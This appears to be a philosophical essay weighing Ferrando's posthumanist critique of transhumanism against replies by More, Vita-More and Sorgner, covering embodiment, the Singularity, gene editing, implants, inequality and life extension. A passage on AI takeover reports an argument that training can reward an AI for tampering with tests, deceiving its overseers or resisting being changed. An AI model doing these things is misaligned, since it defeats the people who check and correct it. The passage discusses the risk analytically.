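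Olson thinks these puzzles are symptoms of a deeper problem, because they also arise for *Star Trek* teleportation, in which the traveller arrives with an ordinary flesh body. The problem is therefore with trying to move a person by sending information. Olson's argument applies even to a transhumanist who loves the human body, so it doesn't show that anyone despises the body. It bears less directly on gradual replacement, which More uses to illustrate how a mind might persist in synthetic parts, because that process involves no scan that could be sent to two machines.

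Ferrando's objection would imply that people considering uploading should think harder about what they would be giving up, while Olson's would imply that they should expect to die and leave a copy behind, an outcome some people might still want.

### Do transhumanists look down on the body?

Transhumanists have often denied that they devalue the body. But Vita-More partly concedes the point in her correction in the thesis footnote, where she writes of looking after the body until other options arrive. People also look after an old car until they can buy a new one. Still, transhumanists can value the body now and want to replace it eventually.

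In her 2013 article, Vita-More describes a human being as a conglomerate of life forms, drawing on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who traced human cells back to ancient bacteria. This is surprisingly close to Ferrando, who makes a similar point with gut microorganisms. Yet Vita-More also writes that, although bodily life is necessary, it is "even more important" to identify the instances of a person's individual life that are to continue. That ranks personhood above the body, and it supports Ferrando's critique better than anything in the Primo Posthuman table.

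In *H+: True Transhumanism*, a reply to the philosopher Don Ihde, More denies that transhumanists find the body disgusting or frightening. The reply was published by Metanexus and reprinted in *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011). More writes that transhumanists regard the body as "a marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering" and want each person to be able to improve it by their own standards. This description is not contemptuous, but it uses the kind of vocabulary Ferrando distrusts. It treats the body as a design with faults and leaves out its ancestry.

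More (2013), in *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism*, adds that transhumanists object only to limits that people have not chosen. More was answering Michael Sandel and Leon Kass, who worry that enhancement would erode humility and a sense of life as a gift. Ferrando doesn't defend a given human nature, so most of the article has no bearing on their critique.

None of these replies names Ferrando. More wrote the reply to Ihde before Ferrando's 2013 article, and the articles by More and Vita-More in the same issue of *Existenz* don't mention Ferrando. The closest Vita-More comes is a footnote observing that the academic humanities are largely postmodernist and have largely contested the worldview behind enhancement. Her 2026 essay rebuts common charges, including that transhumanists want to leave biology behind, but doesn't cite Ferrando either. The footnote in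 the thesis is still the closest to a direct exchange.

In the 2026 essay, Vita-More points to transhumanists' support for regenerative medicine, rejuvenation research and prostheses compatible with living tissue. People who wanted to be rid of their bodies would have little reason to repair them, except to stay alive until they could leave them. It therefore seems doubtful that the movement as a whole devalues the body, though Kurzweil's passage does appear to. Sorgner (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, also warns against treating transhumanists as a single group, and distinguishes a "classic transhumanism" prominent in Silicon Valley from alternative forms.

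### The Singularity as forecast and as judgement

Kurzweil predicts the Singularity, a period of extremely fast change driven by machine intelligence that surpasses ours, which in his version ends in a merger of humans and machines. Ferrando first objects to his account of the history leading up to it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil called human intelligence evolution's "grandest creation" and technology "the next stage of evolution". Ferrando agrees with the theologian Elaine Graham, who called this "a confusion of anthropocentric triumphalism and evolutionary determinism". In Kurzweil's account, humans are the high point of evolution, which was always going to produce them and then machines. But natural selection has no stages to complete, and bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have.

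Ferrando's next objection is that machines would simply inherit the top place, which would leave the ladder standing.

Both objections are to Kurzweil's judgement that the change is a step upward, not to his forecast that it will happen. Whether a person expects machines to overtake us is separate from whether they would welcome it.

The forecast has been more accurate than many critics expected. In 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do an increasing part of the research that produces their successors. A Singularity would need this kind of feedback, but the feedback doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. It also doesn't show that people will merge with the machines, the part of the forecast that matters most to an argument about bodies. Technology would not be a higher form of life than a whale even if every date in Kurzweil's books proved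 correct.

It is unclear how much of this counts against transhumanists in general. In the Metanexus reply, More notes that Kurzweil resists the label "transhumanist". Vita-More says in her 2026 essay that belief in the Singularity is not a defining feature of transhumanism, and that some transhumanists doubt it will happen. More also holds that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable, which is incompatible with the determinism that Graham found in Kurzweil.

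On techno-reductionism, however, More partly agrees with Ferrando. More's "biggest complaint" about many colleagues is that their vision is "overly technocentric", and More finds too little social science even in Kurzweil's work. More's remedy is to define technology broadly enough to include the design of organizations, economies and political systems. Ferrando might welcome this broader scope but could still object that it treats all of these as design problems.

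### Technology and salvation

Ferrando's last objection is that transhumanists expect from technology what believers expect from God. Ferrando remarks in the thesis that immortality returns in transhumanist literature under the name "radical life extension". The idea of techno-enchantment grew in importance in Ferrando's later work, from part of a section on techno-reductionism in the thesis to the chapter "Transhumanism and Techno-Enchantment" in the 2019 book.

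Ferrando's main source here is *The Religion of Technology* (1997) by the historian David Noble. The essay *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes Noble's explanation that he meant "literally and historically" that technology and religion had developed together, so that religious belief still pervades technological work, and not that technology resembles religion or has become a new one. Ferrando mostly draws parallels between transhumanism and religion, which are easier to find but prove less than a shared history would. To make full use of Noble's claim, Ferrando would need to show how religious ideas reached particular transhumanists.

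More provides some of that material in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. More counts the European alchemists, who sought an elixir of life, as "proto-transhumanists", and says that transhumanism can fulfil some of the functions of a religion without faith or a higher power. More also cites a small 2005 study in which people with strong religious views tended to see transhumanism as a competitor to their beliefs. Vita-More replies in 2026 that transhumanists rely on reason and evidence, and have no rites or articles of faith. That is a good answer to the charge that transhumanism is a religion, but Noble was writing about where technologists' hopes come from, and people can pursue a very old hope by scientific methods.

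A hope can be old without being foolish. People prayed for protection from smallpox long before there was a vaccine, and the vaccine worked. Techno-enchantment is a useful criticism only where people treat technology as a separate power that will act on their behalf. More, at least, doesn't treat it that way. In the reply to Ihde, More calls technology "a natural extension and expression of human intellect and will", which is close to Ferrando's own view that technology is part of being human. More does concede that some believers in the Singularity may be prone to "a kind of magical thinking" because they expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost instantly, and Ferrando's term fits those believers well.

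## Evidence from a survey and from real cases: human enhancement in practice

A few transhumanist authors may not be typical of the people who build the technology. In the winter of 2010–11, Ferrando surveyed some of those people at the University of Reading. In later books, she wrote about gene editing, implants and life extension.

### The Reading survey

Kevin Warwick's cybernetics department was an unusual place to conduct the survey. In 1998 Warwick had a chip under his skin that opened doors and turned on lights as he arrived at work. In 2002 surgeons implanted a hundred electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, and he used them from New York to control a robotic arm in Reading. His wife, Irena Warwick, received a simpler implant, and the couple sent signals between their nervous systems.

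More than a hundred undergraduates and doctoral students answered the eleven questions that Ferrando lists in the thesis. Most were men, typically in their early twenties, and the largest ethnic group was white English. Ferrando discusses seven of the questions and reports the most common answers without giving percentages.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you think of a cyborg as he, she, it or none? | Neutral or male for the large majority |
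| Do you think of a robot as he, she, it or none? | Nobody answered "she" |
| Does gender have any role in the production of AI? | Mixed |
| Does it matter whether a man or a woman conceives a robot? | Slightly more "no" than "maybe", with "yes" last |
| Will gender be a significant category in the future? | Mixed |
| Which sex will gain more from AI? | Mostly "I don't know", then male, then female |
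| Will race and ethnicity be significant in the development of AI? | Mixed |

Ferrando concludes that AI may be developing under a predominantly male imagination. Strikingly, no one in the survey thought of a robot as female. But Ferrando groups the neutral answers about cyborgs with the male ones, even though a student who calls a machine "it" hasn't imagined a man. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether engineers picture robots differently from nurses or historians.

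The written comments are more revealing. One respondent thought that a robotic fridge that throws beer to people would probably be a man's invention. Another expected gender to become "obsolete" as people redesigned their bodies or abandoned them through uploading, which is close to the transhumanism Ferrando criticizes. A third, whose view is similar to Ferrando's own, wrote that technology would level gender differences, "but opinions need to change first".

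Only one survey question was about race, and Ferrando says the subject needs much more work. One student predicted that robots would have voices and accents that "will probably be American". Ferrando rephrases this as "white American" and calls it a form of neo-colonization, but the student hadn't mentioned whiteness.

Ferrando also predicted that gender would persist in machines without any biological reason, because people find gendered machines easier to relate to. Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) fit this prediction, as both had female voices when they first went on sale in the United States. The survey was a poor basis for forecasting such products. Nobody in the department pictured a female robot, yet within a few years companies were selling female-sounding assistants to millions of people.

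None of the survey questions were about transhumanism. At most, the answers show that some future engineers brought everyday assumptions about men and women to their work, while others questioned those assumptions.

### Gene editing and the conditions for enhancement

Ferrando does not oppose enhancement, and the thesis includes praise for Warwick for treating technology as part of the body. According to the thesis, surgeons who removed his implant found no infection and saw that blood vessels had grown around it. Ferrando infers that his body had recognized the chip as its own. That is a generous reading, since bodies also grow tissue around foreign objects to wall them off.

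Ferrando is gentler with Warwick than with Natasha Vita-More, whose phrase about nature's "accidental design" Ferrando criticizes as dualist. Ferrando quotes without objection Warwick's statements that he was human "merely due to the hand of fate" and wanted to "upgrade my human form". If Vita-More's phrase separates the self from its body, Warwick's statements do too.

The 2019 book discusses enhancement in three chapters. LaGrandeur (2021) summarizes them and largely agrees with them in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement and Ferrando's Philosophical Posthumanism*. Ferrando's main example is editing human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Parents might use it to raise a child's intelligence, for instance. Ferrando sees a risk of discrimination based on genes, points out that cultures disagree about which traits are valuable, and warns that scientists don't yet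 know how genes affect one another.

Ferrando wants a compromise between precaution and boldness. Under the precautionary principle, people hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Max More's "proactionary principle" requires them to also consider what would be lost by holding it back. Ferrando accepts part of this, because some research may help prevent human extinction. The compromise is reasonable but vague, since it leaves open how much evidence of safety is enough.

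The best-known attempt at heritable editing supports the caution. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. People without a working copy of that gene resist HIV but are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. A Chinese court sent He to prison in 2019.

Commercial interest in embryo editing has since returned. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research into it, a few months after leading gene-therapy organizations had called for a ten-year moratorium. In the United States, a clause that Congress has kept renewing since 2015 stops regulators from considering a clinical trial. Ferrando's worry about discrimination is more immediate, because parents can already choose among embryos without editing them. American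 companies sell tests that rank embryos by predicted disease risk, and in some cases by predicted intelligence.

### Three people with implants

*The Art of Being Posthuman* moves from genes to devices, including those made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Musk wants implants to eventually make healthy people far more intelligent. The company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received one in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thinking. Many of the electrode threads then slipped out of his brain tissue, and engineers had to adjust the software to compensate. By early 2026 about twenty people with severe paralysis or similar conditions had joined the company's trials, and the implants gave them back some control over computers and other devices. Because these uses are treatment, they lend little support yet to either the hope or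 the fear of superhuman minds.

Mark Gasson, a researcher at the University of Reading, had a chip in his hand that opened doors and unlocked his phone. In 2010 he deliberately infected it with a computer virus and showed that the virus could spread to the system that read the chip. The virus did him no physical harm, so the case is mainly a warning about more important devices. The warning proved justified in 2017, when American regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers because hackers could have drained their batteries or changed their pacing.

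The artist Neil Harbisson sees only in shades of grey, and uses an antenna that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. It also detects infrared and ultraviolet light, so it both makes up for a disability and gives him an ability that other people lack. Ferrando writes that the antenna is in his brain, but Harbisson told Raconteur, a business publication, that it is "merged with my skull". The difference matters because carrying sound through bone is much less invasive than putting electrodes in the brain. Harbisson also says that he feels no difference between the antenna and an arm or a nose, which is good evidence for Ferrando's view that technology can become part of a body.

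Other people are less comfortable with their implants. LaGrandeur quotes a patient who received electrical brain stimulation for depression and began to wonder "how much is YOU anymore". Newer versions have an AI controller that adjusts the stimulation automatically and so partly determines what the patient feels.

The patient's experience complicates the debate about "hyperagency", or control over nearly everything about oneself, including one's moods and desires. In the 2013 article, More traces much of the resistance to transhumanism to a fear that human nature and personal identity will lose all shape and meaning. More's opponents Sandel and Kass worry that people will have too much control over themselves, whereas this patient worried about having too little. More wants people to choose their own limits, so a device that sets those limits for them should trouble More as much as it troubles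 LaGrandeur.

LaGrandeur also fears for the privacy of thought, and reports that several Chinese companies have made employees wear caps with sensors that monitor their attention and feelings. LaGrandeur proposes international regulation like that for nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology, but it isn't binding. Ordinary labour law would probably deal with caps at work sooner than a treaty would.

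### The fear of an AI takeover

Ferrando calls the fear of an AI takeover a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, used it to mean a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In Ferrando's version, people who expect machines to replace human beings merge with machines to keep up, and so bring about the replacement they feared.

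This describes some real motives. LaGrandeur reports that Musk sees brain implants as a way for humans to compete with AI. Warwick told an audience in Vienna in 2009 that human beings were "destined to be a subspecies", meaning those who don't merge with technology. LaGrandeur's worry about coercion adds a step that the prophecy needs. If implants made some people better at their jobs, others might feel compelled to get them too. Anyone who refused would fall behind the people with implants, which is different from a takeover by AI.

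Ferrando also regards the fear as an anthropocentric story. The thesis's main example is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who asked whether we would build gods or "our potential exterminators". Ferrando asks why some humans constantly think in terms of war. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and Ferrando argues that in Western stories the machine has taken the role of the slave who may rebel, a role people once assigned to other humans. For contrast, Ferrando cites the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who wrote in 1974 that robots could attain buddhahood.

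The contrast suggests that culture influences how people feel about robots, but a fear shaped by culture can still be correct. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that the way developers train AI systems could lead to an AI takeover. Developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score only approximates what they want. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests. If tampering scores well, training reinforces it. A much more capable system might learn that deceiving its overseers, or preventing them from changing it, also keeps its score high.

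This argument doesn't require the machine to resent its makers or want to rule. Ferrando's own position strengthens it. If AI is, as Ferrando insists, a different type of intelligence that we shouldn't reduce to the human range, we can't assume that it will share human aims or restraints. A system indifferent to living things would also be as dangerous to whales as to us. Ferrando could still say that people are responsible for the danger because they choose what to reward. That would be a reason to change the training or slow it down, but it wouldn't make the danger a myth.

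Transhumanists also disagree about this danger. Sorgner, writing around the start of 2022, thought that an AI able to threaten the species was still far away, because existing systems each did one specialized task, such as playing Go. That description is out of date now that a single model can write software and prove theorems. His other warning, that governments should investigate such threats without building a totalitarian state mainly to prevent them, has held up better.

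### Access, class and profit

Ferrando objects that transhumanists overlook people who are busy surviving. One student at Reading made a similar point, predicting that the richest countries would get the new technologies first. Ferrando also cites Katherine Hayles, who complained that magazines described the change into the posthuman as universal when it affected only a small fraction of the world's population.

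James Hughes gave the fullest transhumanist answer in *Citizen Cyborg*. He argues that a ban wouldn't stop the rich, who could buy enhancements abroad or illegally, so he wants governments to check that enhancements are safe and subsidize them for people who can't afford them, as many do with medical care. This is a strong reply to calls to ban enhancement as unfair, though Ferrando isn't proposing a ban. It also deals only with who receives the finished product. In *Dialogue on Posthuman Life, Death and COVID-19* (Ferrando and Datta, 2021), Ferrando points out that most laptops contain minerals from places such as Congo, where mining in rebel-held areas has destroyed human and non-human life. Equal access to laptops wouldn't help the people who live near those mines.

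Sorgner accepts much of the complaint. In a reply to the Nigerian scholar Leo Igwe, who had observed that transhumanist literature mostly draws on life in Western societies, he calls this a central concern that many transhumanists have neglected. But he denies that bringing Western medicines to other cultures is a new form of colonialism. He argues that it makes sense to cure a disease with a drug that has passed rigorous tests, and that the task is to make the drug affordable. He distinguishes this from trying to change people's religion, which no test could justify.

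Sorgner is right about medicines, but his example concerns treating illness, while most of the argument with Ferrando is about enhancement. He also endorses Peter Singer's argument that people should relieve suffering before spending money on luxuries. By that standard, a memory implant for a healthy person would have to wait until everyone had malaria drugs, which is close to Ferrando's complaint about priorities.

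Imanaka (2021), a friendlier critic with a background in business ethics, thinks Ferrando doesn't go far enough. *Capitalism in Philosophical Posthumanism* finds that Ferrando's 2019 book pays little attention to economics. For example, Ferrando imagines computers that are better for the body and the environment, and Imanaka argues that such designs are rare because they don't easily make a profit. Imanaka also wants the book's account of slavery to include the people who grew rich from it, because they needed a theory that made their victims less than human.

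Imanaka's point about profit also applies to implants. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting the artificial retinas it had sold to more than 350 blind people. When some of those devices later failed, their owners had nobody to repair them. These patients were in trouble because a machine that was part of them depended on a business, not because anyone had made a mistake about mind and body.

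Imanaka also raises a harder problem for Ferrando, taken from Rosi Braidotti. Companies that trade in genes and cells already ignore the line between humans and other living things, because they can make money from both. So blurring that line, as posthumanists recommend, doesn't by itself make anyone freer. Ferrando needs an account of who owns and controls the results, and the more recent interest in data and its sale partly provides one.

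### Longer lives

In *The Art of Being Posthuman*, Ferrando suggests that life extension could cause overpopulation. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly fall, because women are having fewer children. This makes overpopulation less likely than it sounds. The UN assumed ordinary gains in lifespan, but even a radical change would take effect slowly. In 2010 Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova modelled a Sweden in which people stopped ageing at sixty, and its population grew by only 22 per cent in a century.

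In the long run, population growth depends mostly on birth rates. Suppose each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, which is roughly what happens when women average 1.6 children. Even if nobody ever died, the total would never exceed four times the size of the first generation, because 1 + ¾ + (¾)² + … adds up to 4. But if each generation were as large as the last, a population without deaths would grow forever. Ferrando's concern is therefore justified if people become nearly immortal and birth rates are at replacement level, but much weaker if people live only a few extra decades.

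Sorgner discusses the same problem in reply to the philosopher Mirko Garasic, who couldn't see how he would reconcile longer lives with care for the environment. Sorgner expects birth rates to keep falling as health, education and lifespans improve, as they have in the past, so that the population never reaches twelve billion. But much of the past decline is due to contraception, girls' schooling and the survival of young children, and a drug that kept eighty-year-olds healthy would affect none of these. Rich people, who consume the most, would also probably get the treatment first, so environmental damage could rise well before the population did.

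Sorgner also argues that nobody can harm people who don't exist yet, and leaves their interests mainly to governments. Ferrando, who asks individuals to change even what they eat for the sake of other species, is unlikely to accept that governments should have most of the responsibility.

Ferrando's deeper doubt is whether a longer life would be a better one. In the dialogue with Datta, Ferrando is "not necessarily against" radical life extension but doesn't think it would add much to the experience of existing. People would still die eventually, and Ferrando values the thought of death because it pushes us to decide what matters. In *Hyperagency and Hope*, the abstract of a 2009 talk, More accuses critics of transhumanism of idolizing the "natural" limits of human biology. The accusation doesn't quite fit Ferrando, who would allow people to extend their lives. But Ferrando offers little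 evidence that the extra years would add so little, and many people who have watched a parent decline would probably disagree.
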